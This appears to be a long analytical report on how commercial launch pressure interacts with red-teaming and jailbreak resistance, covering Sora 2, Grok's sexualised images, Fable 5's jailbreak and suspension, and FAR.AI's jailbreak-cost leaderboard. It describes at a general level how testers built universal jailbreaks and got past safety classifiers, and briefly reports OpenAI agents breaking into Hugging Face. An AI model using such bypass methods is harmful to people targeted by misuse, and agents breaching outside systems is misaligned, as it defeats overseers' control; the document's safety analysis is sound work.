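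Less than a year later, the *Financial Times* reported that testing had become much shorter. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, testers had six months with GPT-4 but only days with o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025. TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025) adds that testers discovered some of GPT-4's worrying abilities only after two months. At that pace, a test lasting days would have missed them. In Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*, one of o3's testers complains that testing was more thorough when the technology mattered less.

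Some of the criticism concerned which models OpenAI tested. The company had promised to train special copies of its models to see how dangerous someone could make them, but had done so only with older, less capable ones. It also tested unfinished versions, which a former employee called bad practice. OpenAI replied that these versions were almost identical to the released models and that automation had made testing faster. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, thought the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

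Outside testers had mixed experiences. METR, a nonprofit that measures dangerous abilities in AI systems, received an early version of GPT-4.5 a week before its release in February 2025. In TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR says it tested o3 quickly and with simple tools, and that more effort would probably have produced higher scores. That summer, though, METR's *Progress Report* (2025) called its evaluation of GPT-5 "a big step forward". OpenAI had answered a checklist of questions about the model, and METR had used another AI system to review the model's reasoning. The praise was for the depth of the test, which can improve even when time is short.

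None of these accounts links a short test to a particular exploit. Most of the tests measured what a model could do once it complied with a request, but a hostile user first has to get it to comply. Longer testing doesn't guarantee protection. A user got Bing Chat to reveal its hidden instructions a day after its announcement, despite months of red teaming.

### What a demonstration rewards

Presenters choose the requests for a product demonstration in advance, and a refusal makes the demonstration dull. A team preparing for one therefore has reason to make its model more fluent and less likely to refuse, much as Meta's team raised Galactica's temperature to improve its prose.

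Mistakes in a demonstration can be very expensive. In February 2023, Google's first demonstration of its chatbot Bard included a factual error, and its parent company lost $100 billion in market value in one day, according to Tercek's *The AI Arms Race intensifies the bizarre dynamics*. Investors may have been reacting as much to Microsoft's lead as to the error. But a company that had just lost that much would check the answers in its next demonstration very carefully, and might do less testing of requests that no presenter would make.

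A similar pressure applied to everyday use at xAI. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin report in *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users* that Musk, who founded the company, promoted a measure called "user active seconds", the time people spend talking to Grok. Refusals tend to end conversations, so they would lower this figure. The evidence that such pressure weakens safeguards is mostly indirect, because companies rarely record weakening a safeguard to make a product more appealing.

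### Reviewers without a veto

Google's reviewers had more influence before ChatGPT. In 2020 the company built a chatbot called Meena and decided it was too risky to release. After ChatGPT, Google's top lawyer, Kent Walker, told a council of research and safety executives that releasing AI was the company's priority and asked them to fast-track projects, according to Communications Today's *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, a *New York Times* article from April 2023. Google also declared a "code red" and proposed a "green lane" to shorten its reviews of potential harms (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023). At Meta, employees circulated memos asking for faster approvals.

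In March 2023 two Google reviewers recommended blocking Bard, which they believed made inaccurate and dangerous statements. Their director, Jen Gennai, removed the recommendation and, according to two people familiar with the process, played down the risks. Gennai said she had corrected mistaken assumptions and added risks to the document. She also said that reviewers were not supposed to weigh in on whether to proceed, because Bard was an experiment. On either account, the reviewers could describe a problem but not stop the launch. Their objections may still have had some effect, since Google said it had limited Bard's first release because of internal debates.

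In 2022, ethicists and other employees at Microsoft warned that the planned chatbot could spread disinformation and weaken critical thinking. The company broke up most of its Ethics and Society team that October and laid off the remaining members in mid-March 2023, about five weeks after announcing Bing Chat. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said that experts across the company had worked on Bing and that hundreds of employees still worked on ethics.

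Microsoft's ethicists had warned of different harms from those that made headlines. Microsoft limited Bing Chat's conversations because the chatbot became hostile to its users. Complaints from its trial in India had described that fault more accurately than the ethicists' warnings had. If the ethicists had been able to block the launch, they might have delayed it without anyone fixing the fault.

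### Who pays for a failure

Communications Today reports that Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, warned in an internal email in March 2023 that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry about problems the company could fix later. He argued that the first company to introduce a product wins in the long term, sometimes by a matter of weeks.

A made-up example shows why a company might accept this argument even if its tests measured the risk correctly. Suppose that delaying a launch by a month would cost the company $20 million in lost customers. Launching now would cause $50 million of harm, but only $5 million of it would fall on the company, through refunds, lawsuits and damage to its reputation, and the rest would fall on strangers. If a delay would prevent all of the harm, it would be worth $30 million overall, but the company would make $15 million more by launching now. It would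 gain from waiting only if it bore more than 40% of the harm.

Competition makes waiting more expensive. If every company delayed by a month, customers would have nowhere else to go, and each company's loss from waiting might fall from $20 million to $2 million. Each would then prefer to wait, because $2 million is less than the $5 million it would otherwise pay for the harm. But no company can rely on the others to wait unless a rule applies to all of them. The example leaves out what users gain from having the product a month earlier, which could be a good reason to launch.

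### Sora 2

OpenAI released Sora 2, which makes realistic video with sound, on 30 September 2025. People had been making sexual and deceptive fakes of celebrities and classmates for years, so similar misuse of Sora 2 was easy to predict. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) lists using people's likenesses without consent among the main risks. At launch, OpenAI admitted people by invitation, blocked uploads of photorealistic images of people, and refused to generate videos of public figures from text. Users could appear in videos only if they had agreed through a feature called cameo.

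OpenAI had also looked for ways around these rules. Outside red teamers tried to jailbreak the system, and OpenAI turned their attacks into thousands of test prompts. Its filters blocked 98.4% of sexual videos that used a likeness and 95.1% of violent videos. At the 98.4% rate, about 1,600 of 100,000 similar attempts would get past the filters. The real number might be lower, because OpenAI measured only the filters on finished videos, and other filters check the prompt first. It might also be higher, because users can change tactics after a refusal.

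OpenAI published no rate for false but non-sexual videos of real people and didn't say how long the testing took. For the first Sora, red teamers in nine countries worked from September into December 2024 and tested more than 15,000 generations, according to OpenAI's *Sora System Card*.

Three days after the launch of Sora 2, Newsio's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 is putting safety and censorship to the test* (2025) reported that some users had got round its protections. Users could make other offensive videos without an exploit, because the rule on public figures didn't cover dead people. In October OpenAI paused videos of Martin Luther King Jr. after his estate complained about disrespectful ones. The company later relaxed one of its launch restrictions. SecurityBrief Asia reported that users would be able to upload photographs of family and friends if they stated that those people had consented, with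 stricter moderation of the results. A dishonest user could falsely claim to have that consent. Sora has been unavailable since 26 April 2026, according to a notice on OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025).

### Grok's images of real people

xAI had far more warning. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, reports that Grok's new image generator was already producing sexual images of people without their consent in August 2024. One person who worked on the generator told Siddiqui and colleagues that, from the spring of 2025, users often asked Grok to "undress" someone, and that it complied about 90% of the time. A post in June about such requests drew more than 27 million views. Safety staff at the social network X, which belongs to xAI, repeatedly warned managers that the tools could produce illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. They also had trouble finding out which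 team at xAI to contact.

xAI's own safety team, which was responsible for preventing major harms, had two or three people for most of 2025. In early December three senior employees working on safety and model behaviour announced that they were leaving. That month xAI built its image-editing tools into X, where anyone with an account could use them.

The misuse spread within days. On 31 December Musk posted a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini, and users began asking for similar pictures of women and children. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images publicly on X in the next nine days, or about 340 a minute, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

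Conger and colleagues estimated that at least 41% of these images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, examined a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period and estimated that about three million were sexualised images of men, women or children. The sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, which suggests about 23,000 in total (roughly 18,000 to 28,000, given sampling error). The nonprofit counted images of people in swimwear as well as in sexual poses, so some of the images may have been legal.

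Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors and that "adversarial hacking" of Grok's prompts might sometimes produce something unexpected. That explanation fits poorly with the millions of images Grok made in response to plain requests. Whatever their motives, many of the people who requested them were not hostile users in the sense used here, because xAI let them make a picture of a stranger in a bikini without having to get past a safeguard.

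X limited image creation to paying users on 8 January 2026, and a week later stopped Grok's account from putting real people in revealing clothing. At first, the limits did not cover Grok's separate app and website. Ofcom (2026), the British communications regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January and later welcomed the changes to Grok's account. According to SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026), the regulator would also examine whether X had updated its risk assessment before making significant changes. Several governments took action, including Malaysia, which imposed a ban. OECD's *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images* (2026) notes that some bans ended after new safety measures. xAI began recruiting more safety staff.

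These measures didn't end the misuse. In June, Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reported that *Wired* had found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes on Grok's website. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters investigation in which Grok still produced sexualised images after users said the person had not consented. By October, nine months after opening its case, Ofcom was deciding whether X had broken the law.

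The European Commission's investigation was also still open in December. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, notes that EU law already required X to assess the risks of its services. X had published three annual reports without assessing Grok, and one of them rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle therefore doubts that Europe's new ban on "nudification" tools will help much unless regulators also enforce the older rules.

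OpenAI and xAI faced similar competition and the same kind of obvious risk, but OpenAI blocked most videos of real people from the start. Competition alone therefore can't explain what happened with Grok.

### Normalisation of deviance

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. A rubber seal in one of its booster rockets had failed in cold weather. Engineers had found damaged seals after earlier flights, but each time they and their managers analysed the damage, judged the risk acceptable and approved another flight. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance, in which people get so used to a departure from what they once considered safe that it no longer seems like one. Vaughan argued that NASA's managers believed, after years of reviews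 and successful flights, that they understood the problem, and that they had not broken the rules or knowingly gambled with lives.

The idea does not fit Google's launch of Bard well. In 2023 Google accepted a risk that it had rejected in 2020, but it changed its standard quickly after a rival's success, and its reviewers objected until the end.

OpenAI's testing times are a better match. In 2024, a member of its team said of GPT-4o's compressed week of testing, "Let's not do it again." By April 2025, testers said they had only days, and Heidecke considered the balance between speed and thoroughness a good one. OpenAI may have become used to shorter tests, or its automated tests may have become faster. To tell these apart, it could run a long test on a model it had already tested quickly and count what the quick test missed.

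In Grok's case, X's "low risk" rating resembles NASA's repeated finding that the damage to the seals was acceptable. But the engineers Vaughan studied thought they were working within the rules, whereas X's safety staff warned that the images might be illegal. If Siddiqui and colleagues' account is right, managers heard the warnings and carried on, which is much closer to the deliberate risk-taking that Vaughan rejected as an explanation for Challenger.

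Normalisation of deviance may best describe the industry's attitude to jailbreaks. Microsoft withdrew Tay within a day, but seven years later it kept Bing Chat running and limited the length of conversations. By 2026, developers were saying before a launch that somebody would probably find a universal jailbreak. Companies had also found that they could survive failures. Mollman (2023) argued that Microsoft was ahead in AI in February 2023 partly because of the Tay disaster. That October, Meyer (2023) wrote in *Microsoft took a chance by igniting the AI race* that the gamble seemed to be working out well for the company. Average daily downloads of Grok were 72% higher in the first 19 days of January 2026 than in the same days of December, although the effect of the publicity can't be separated from that of xAI's other efforts to attract users.

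Companies may have learned, correctly, that most jailbreaks do little damage and are quick to fix. That experience misleads them if they apply it to rarer and more serious failures, as NASA did when it took a damaged seal as evidence that the next one would hold. A company also can't patch everything. X could stop Grok from making more images, but it couldn't recall the copies people had saved. Legal costs may also come later. Clubic reports that SpaceX, which bought xAI, estimated the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million.

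### The case for launching early

Some failures appear only in public use. Before ChatGPT launched, OpenAI had no comparable record of what a million strangers would ask the chatbot, and more laboratory testing would not have produced one. This argument supports launching when the likely harm is small and reversible. It is a poor defence of Grok because xAI already had reports of the misuse from its own product.

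Delaying a launch also has drawbacks. People wait longer for a useful tool, and some of them will use a rival's product with weaker safeguards in the meantime. A cautious company that always launches last may end up with little influence over how the industry behaves. The size of these drawbacks is hard to estimate, and the companies that estimate it profit from launching.

Developers have sometimes delayed releases for safety work. OpenAI held back some of GPT-4o's audio and video features for this reason, and Anthropic added safety staff before launching Fable 5. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused some work and delayed GPT-6 Astra while it re-evaluated its safety practices. That delay followed a serious failure, in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. OpenAI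 admitted that earlier signals could have prompted a faster response.

OpenAI also split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks and moved the work into the teams that build the systems. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* gives the argument in favour, which is that warnings sent to a central team can be filed and forgotten, whereas specialists who sit with the engineers may get problems fixed. But those specialists may find it harder to oppose a launch that their colleagues have worked towards for months.

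### Never looked for, missed or accepted

Deadlines and competition matter in different ways depending on what the developer knew before launch.

| Failure | What happened before launch | Basis for the judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Tay posts whatever users dictate | Never looked for | Microsoft called it an oversight |
| Luda's word filters fail against rephrased requests | Looked for and missed | Scatter Lab expected harassment and had blocked certain words |
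| Bing Chat becomes hostile | Found, but perhaps not by the people deciding on the launch | A trial user had complained on Microsoft's forum |
| ChatGPT gives in to jailbreaks | Found and accepted | OpenAI warned of it on launch day |
| Bard makes false statements | Found and accepted | Two reviewers recommended blocking the release |
| Sora 2 users get past its filters | Some found and accepted, others possibly missed | OpenAI measured imperfect filters and warned that some misuse would get through |
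| Grok undresses real people | Found and accepted | Staff had warned managers, and Grok was already doing it |

GPT-4o isn't in the table because nobody has publicly traced a particular failure to its week of tests. Some of the other judgements could change if more documents became public. For example, Bing Chat's failure would move to "found and accepted" if an email showed that the launch team had read the complaint from India.

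Extra time for hostile testing would have helped most with the first two failures. For Bard and Grok, the people who found the problem needed the authority to delay the launch, or a manager willing to delay it.

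## Does heavier testing before launch close the gap?

By 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were reporting thousands of hours of expert attacks and hundreds of thousands of hours of computing in their testing before a launch. This work seems to have made low-effort, public attacks much less effective against their models, but specialists still get past at least some of the safeguards within hours or days. Claude Fable 5, one of the most heavily tested models, went offline three days after its launch because of a jailbreak that Anthropic considered minor.

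### From GPT-5 to GPT-5.6

OpenAI reported about 5,000 hours of red teaming for GPT-5, released in August 2025, which is about two and a half years of full-time work for one person. Within 24 hours, NeuralTrust still got the model to explain how to make a petrol bomb. But the number of hours doesn't show what the testers tried. If they had spent nearly all of their time on biological weapons, they could have done excellent work without ever asking about petrol bombs.

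OpenAI was trying hard to stop GPT-5.5 from helping with cyberattacks, but in 2026 experts at UK AISI built a universal jailbreak for such requests in six hours.

OpenAI increased its testing again for GPT-5.6, which it released to everyone in July 2026 after a limited preview. Its automated search for universal jailbreaks used more than 700,000 GPU-hours, or about 80 years on a single chip. OpenAI then tried the best jailbreak from this search on CyberGym, a set of tasks in which a model has to reproduce known flaws in real software. With the blocking safeguards off, the jailbroken model completed 83.0% of the tasks, compared with 83.6% for the model without the jailbreak, so the jailbreak barely reduced its ability. With the safeguards on, the jailbroken model completed 10.0%, which fell to 0% after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards.

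That zero applies to a single attack, which OpenAI had studied before it changed the safeguards. It is much weaker evidence of how well the safeguards would stop attacks OpenAI hadn't seen.

Four private firms also attacked GPT-5.6 for more than a month, and OpenAI fixed everything they found before the launch. UK AISI tested the model in several rounds, and OpenAI made repairs between them. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round, often within hours. Some worked throughout long tasks, such as finding a software flaw and writing code to exploit it, without seeming to make the model less skilled. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each jailbreak, but UK AISI expected that more testing would turn up similar ones.

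Jailbreaks that keep working throughout a long task are especially worrying, because OpenAI's protection against serious cyberattacks relies partly on the dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model that they take. If a jailbreak gets each request past the safeguards 95% of the time, an attack that needs 100 requests will finish without a block only about 0.6% of the time. An attacker can try again after a block, but each block gives OpenAI another chance to notice the account. A jailbreak that works on practically every request removes this protection.

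### What inside access changes

When UK AISI attacked GPT-5.6, its testers could read the reasoning of the model that decides what to block, knew the exact wording of the rules, and saw immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. An ordinary attacker sees only that an attempt has failed and has to guess why.

Such feedback can greatly shorten a search, as in the earlier example of guessing a number. Ordinary attackers would therefore probably need much longer than UK AISI did, though nobody has published an estimate.

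OpenAI gives testers this access so they can find more flaws in the time available, but it also makes the results harder to interpret. OpenAI could measure the effect by giving a second, equally skilled team only a customer's account and comparing how long each team takes to find flaws. A large difference would mean that the safeguards depend heavily on secrecy, which may not last (Microsoft's hidden rules for Bing Chat stayed secret for one day).

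UK AISI's experts needed six hours to break GPT-5.5 and often only hours to break GPT-5.6, but the testing conditions may have differed, so the results do not show whether the newer model was harder to break. OpenAI's tests suggest that any improvement came from the safeguards around the model. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version, resisted jailbreaks about as well as GPT-5.5 when tested without them. OpenAI says that Sol with its safeguards blocks roughly ten times as much potentially harmful cybersecurity activity as earlier models did. On a set of examples chosen to be difficult, the monitoring system caught 94.8% of the dangerous biological cases but only 80.6% of the cybersecurity ones.

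### How Anthropic tested Fable 5

Anthropic took a stricter approach with Fable 5, blocking many harmless requests to catch more of the dangerous ones. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, its own teams, the US government, UK AISI and private organisations attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours in total without finding a universal jailbreak.

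Anthropic chose cybersecurity tasks that older Claude models could usually complete, so that if an attack failed to get Fable 5 to complete one, the likely reason would be its safeguards and not a lack of skill.

Most of the results were good. Anthropic reports that one partner sent harmful requests one at a time, with and without 30 public jailbreaks, and Fable 5 helped with none of them. The firm 10a Labs spent about 20 hours trying to get ransomware and failed. But Trajectory Labs got a model behind nearly the same safeguards to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser. Trajectory Labs had developed its method against an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days to adapt the method to the version Anthropic launched. It spent about five more days on a published technique without finding a universal jailbreak.

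UK AISI made more progress. Within a few hours it had a jailbreak that got answers to single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, it could sometimes get the model to complete several steps of a longer attack, but not reliably a whole one. UK AISI warned against comparing these times with its other tests, because it had little time and had to adapt its methods. It was still working on the jailbreak when Fable 5 launched. Anthropic could therefore truthfully say that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, even though a capable team was partway to one.

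The outside firms mostly attacked Claude Opus 4.8 behind very similar safeguards, rather than Fable 5 itself, as did the people who made the 100,000 attempts in the public bug bounty. A private contest on Fable 5 drew 2,000 submissions, none of them successful. Testing on a different model probably makes little difference to the classifier that reads conversations. But another safeguard checks the model's internal activity for warning signs, and Anthropic has to train that one separately for each model.

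Anthropic also forecast that the classifiers would withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. That forecast is easier to check than its undated warning about universal jailbreaks.

### The Amazon report and the suspension

Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, tested Fable 5 after its launch on 9 June 2026. They found a way to get the model to identify software flaws that it had refused to look for, and Amazon told Anthropic about it.

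The finding reached the government partly by chance. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites people familiar with Amazon, who say that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day and said he was worried about the cyberattack skills of all the leading models, not just Anthropic's. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

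On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that at 1 p.m. the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards that only trusted partners could use. The source said the government mentioned a "national security threat" but gave no details.

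The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It used export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive technology abroad, to forbid access by any foreign national. This included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone.

### Two accounts of the dispute

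David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, gave the government's account on X the next day (summarised in Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, 2026). He said a partner trusted by both sides had found a way past the barrier between Fable 5 and the unrestricted skills of Mythos. By his account, the government asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and "reluctantly" imposed the controls after he refused. Sacks accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety, although the company had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon.

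This argument has some force. Anthropic had described Mythos-class models as too dangerous for the general public and said safeguards made Fable 5 an exception. An official who heard that someone had got past those safeguards could reasonably conclude that the danger was now public. Another official told Axios that other companies' models were not a comparable threat because they did not reach the level of Mythos. A source familiar with the government's thinking called Anthropic "overly confident" and said the order would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the flaw or pause access.

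Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed only a few simple, known flaws. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak were reason enough to recall a model, nobody could release a leading model. It also found that less capable models could identify the same flaws. Anthropic later reported that all eight other models it tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, could write the same attack demonstration that Amazon's researchers had got from Fable 5.

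Security specialists mostly sided with the company. About 100 of them signed an open letter organised by Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the letter's argument that models like Mythos are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks". Katie Moussouris, who thought the model had been doing ordinary defensive work, also signed. She was not a wholly independent judge, because she had read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request.

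Anthropic has the better evidence on how serious this jailbreak is. It ran the comparison with other models itself, but most of those models are public, so others can repeat it. The government was concerned about what Mythos could do without safeguards, and Amazon's method does not seem to have unlocked those capabilities.

The disagreement over Amodei's refusal is harder to settle, though both accounts could be true. A company that thought a flaw was minor and had 90 minutes to respond might well have refused to withdraw its main product, and it could not have trained and tested a proper fix in that time.

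The jailbreak may not have been the government's only reason. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out, after disagreements over which organisations Anthropic had given access to Mythos. Tom's Hardware cites a Semafor report that officials suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic said officials never raised this when discussing the jailbreak, and Sacks denied that earlier disputes with the company were a factor. If other worries contributed, even a model with no known jailbreak might have faced government action.

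### The fix and its cost

Anthropic trained a new safety classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after its suspension. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the settlement a "fragile truce". Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to warn it promptly of significant jailbreaks.

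The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming. Moussouris had predicted that Anthropic could not meaningfully fix the flaw and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders, who have to find a program's flaws before they can repair them. Anthropic did block the technique, so she was wrong about that part, but the side effect was roughly what she expected.

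When attacks are rare, a classifier can block far more harmless requests than attacks. As a made-up example, suppose one programming request in 10,000 comes from an attacker, and a classifier blocks 99% of those requests and 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it would block 99 attacks and about 10,000 harmless requests, or about 100 false alarms for every attack stopped. Cutting the error rate on harmless requests to 0.1% would reduce this to about ten.

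By September, Anthropic had changed what it counted as misuse. According to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 lets anyone search source code for flaws but still refuses to search compiled programs, the form in which most software reaches users. Defenders usually have the source code, which attackers often lack. This policy would permit much of what Amazon's researchers got from Fable 5 in June.

The change makes the June episode look stranger. The government shut down a model partly because it would find flaws in source code, Anthropic spent two weeks training a classifier to block this, and about two months later the company offered much the same ability to everyone. Both decisions may have been right, since Fable 5 was new in June and caution did less harm than another shutdown would have. But a count of jailbreaks depends on what the developer forbids, so a developer can reduce it by improving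 the safeguards or by forbidding less.

### Was this an underestimate?

When Anthropic released Fable 5, it said that every safeguard in the industry was vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, so it did not underestimate the chance of one like Amazon's.

Its forecast that the classifiers would hold for several days is harder to judge, because it did not define what would count as breaking them. UK AISI got answers to single questions within hours but still could not reliably complete a long attack after more than two days. The forecast was wrong if a single dangerous answer counts as a break, but it may have been right if only a complete attack does.

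Anthropic seems to have misjudged how others would react. As with Galactica, the reaction depended on what the developer had promised. A company that calls a model too dangerous to release without special safeguards should expect alarm when someone gets past any of them, even if the result is harmless. Anthropic understood the difference between a minor and a universal jailbreak, but officials had no agreed way to tell them apart and heard about this one from a worried business partner.

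More red teaming would not have helped much. A tester could easily have found Amazon's method, since programmers ask for repairs to faulty code every day, but might have dismissed it as harmless. A rehearsal with officials would have been more useful. Anthropic had told the government several times about the planned launch, and according to a source close to the company, nobody objected. Anthropic could also have asked which kinds of jailbreak would lead the government to act and how quickly the company would have to respond.

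The government's source argued that Anthropic should have paused access as soon as it learned of the problem. In hindsight, a pause of a day or two would have been far less disruptive than 19 days offline. But if Anthropic paused its model for every narrow jailbreak, the model would hardly ever be available.

### A scale for jailbreaks

The dispute led Anthropic to propose its 0-to-4 scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks. The scale runs from "informational" to "critical", according to ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards*. Two of the four criteria describe what a jailbreak gives an attacker, and two describe how soon it could cause real harm.

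Amazon's jailbreak might score as follows:

| Criterion | Question | Possible rating |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Low. Weaker public models found the same flaws |
| Breadth | On how many kinds of attack does it work? | Probably low. It mostly revealed flaws, and demonstrated an attack on one |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little work does it take to turn it into an attack? | Mixed. The request was simple, but the researchers did several steps by hand |
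| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the method? | High. The press described it within days |

The two sides may have failed to address each other's arguments because they focused on different rows of the table. The last two rows describe a simple trick that anyone could copy, while the first shows that the trick gives attackers nothing new. The first row should count most, because a jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools does little harm however easily it spreads. A simple average would obscure this by weighting all four ratings equally.

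With a shared scale, Anthropic and the government could have argued about something more precise than whether the jailbreak was "serious", but they would still have had to agree on who does the scoring. Capability gain is the hardest rating for outsiders to check, because it requires testing the same task on many other models, and a developer has an interest in a low score. Anthropic has promised to share new safeguards with the government for independent testing, and government testers could also rate the jailbreaks.

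On this scale, "no critical jailbreak" is a weaker claim than "no universal jailbreak". Anthropic made the stronger claim about Fable 5 in June. In September, it reported that it had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5, Opus 5 or Fable 5.1. It describes a critical jailbreak as one that is universal, easy to find and easy to use, on a model that gives attackers a lot of help. A universal jailbreak that only a few experts could find might not count as critical.

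### Four models under the same attacks

Developers test their own models in different ways, so their results are hard to compare. In July 2026 the research nonprofit FAR.AI attacked four leading models under identical conditions. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes how FAR.AI broke known jailbreaks into parts and built a program that recombined them into a vast range of new attacks. FAR.AI sent the models several hundred thousand prompts about chemical, biological, cyber and other serious threats. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one of these areas. It then estimated how much an attacker using the same program would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak.

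Grok 4.5 was the cheapest to break. An attack that worked in every area cost $58 to find, and one for cyberattacks alone cost $24. Breaking Gemini 3.1 Pro also cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one in this way would probably cost more than $14,000.

A gap this large probably reflects a real difference in safeguards. Some of the successful attacks used parts that anyone could find online in about fifteen minutes, so people with no special skill could break the two weaker models. FAR.AI says every weakness it found has a known defence that other developers already use.

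But the method could find only attacks made from the parts it started with, so it could easily miss one based on a new idea. An expert who learns from each refusal would do better, and for some models, expert help increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. The definition excluded narrow jailbreaks, so a method like Amazon's would not have counted even if the program had found it. FAR.AI also held back some attacks, and calls its results a minimum standard, not proof that a model is secure.

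The testing of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a test can miss. Before the launch, UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing and expected to find more. Weeks later, FAR.AI found none. OpenAI had blocked the specific jailbreaks that UK AISI reported, but the difference in attackers probably mattered more. UK AISI used experts with inside access, while FAR.AI imitated someone with little skill and a small budget.

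The dollar figures measure how hard it is to find a jailbreak with FAR.AI's program, not what a criminal would pay for one. Even $14,000 is not much for a gang that expects to earn millions from ransomware. Once someone has found a jailbreak, others can copy it for free.

The developers of the two stronger models reported heavy testing, but they had also spent more than a year building layered defences. Four models are too few to separate the effects of the two. Testing can show a developer where its defences are weak, but it improves security only if the developer then strengthens them.

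The comparison also shows that one careful developer can achieve little alone, because an attacker whom Fable 5 refuses can turn to Grok 4.5. Strong safeguards on the best model still matter if it can do something dangerous that the others can't. If a weaker model can do the same job, the main effect of those safeguards is that the attacker switches models. Anthropic made the same point in its own defence when it said that other models could find the flaws in Amazon's report.

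### Results from the autumn

The system cards of autumn 2026 suggest that the strongest safeguards did not weaken. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5.1 resisted an automated attacker about as well as Fable 5 did and blocked far fewer harmless programming requests. The classifier may have improved, but the new policy on source code also helps, since a request that Anthropic now permits can no longer be a false alarm. Anthropic also removed two tasks from the test and added seven, so it reran the older models to make the comparison fair.

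Gray Swan's automated attacker tried 24 pieces of code, each with a known flaw. It got Fable 5.1 to identify the flaws and sometimes to write inputs that demonstrated them, which the policy allows, but it never got the model to produce a working attack. Similarly, none of the four firms OpenAI hired to test GPT-6 Astra found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria.

Progress in cybersecurity did not extend to every other subject. Anthropic also sends its models plainly harmful requests on 16 subjects in seven languages. Without the extra instructions from Anthropic's own app, Fable 5.1 gave a harmless answer 94.7% of the time, compared with 96.9% for Fable 5. Opus 5 scored 96.3%, and most of Fable 5.1's shortfall against it came from questions about illegal drugs. Fable 5.1 often refused the question but then gave practical details intended to make drug use safer. Anthropic grades this test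 strictly, and with its app's instructions both Fable models scored about 99.5%. But other companies build products on the model without those instructions, and a hostile user may find it easier to get embarrassing answers from those products.

### What the extra effort buys

Fixing the jailbreaks that testers find helps less when many others remain or when the others are easy to find. Suppose a system has 100 universal jailbreaks, all equally hard to find, and the developer removes 20 of them. An attacker who searches at random will need only about 25% longer to find one. To make the search take ten times as long, the developer would have to remove 90 of the 100.

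Testing helps much more if some jailbreaks are easier to find than others. Suppose an attacker would need 100 hours on average to find any particular one of ten easy jailbreaks, and 10,000 hours for any particular one of 90 hard ones. The attacker would find the first jailbreak after about nine hours on average. Testers will mostly find the easy ones too. If the developer removes all ten, the average rises to about 111 hours, roughly twelve times as long, even though 90% of the jailbreaks remain.

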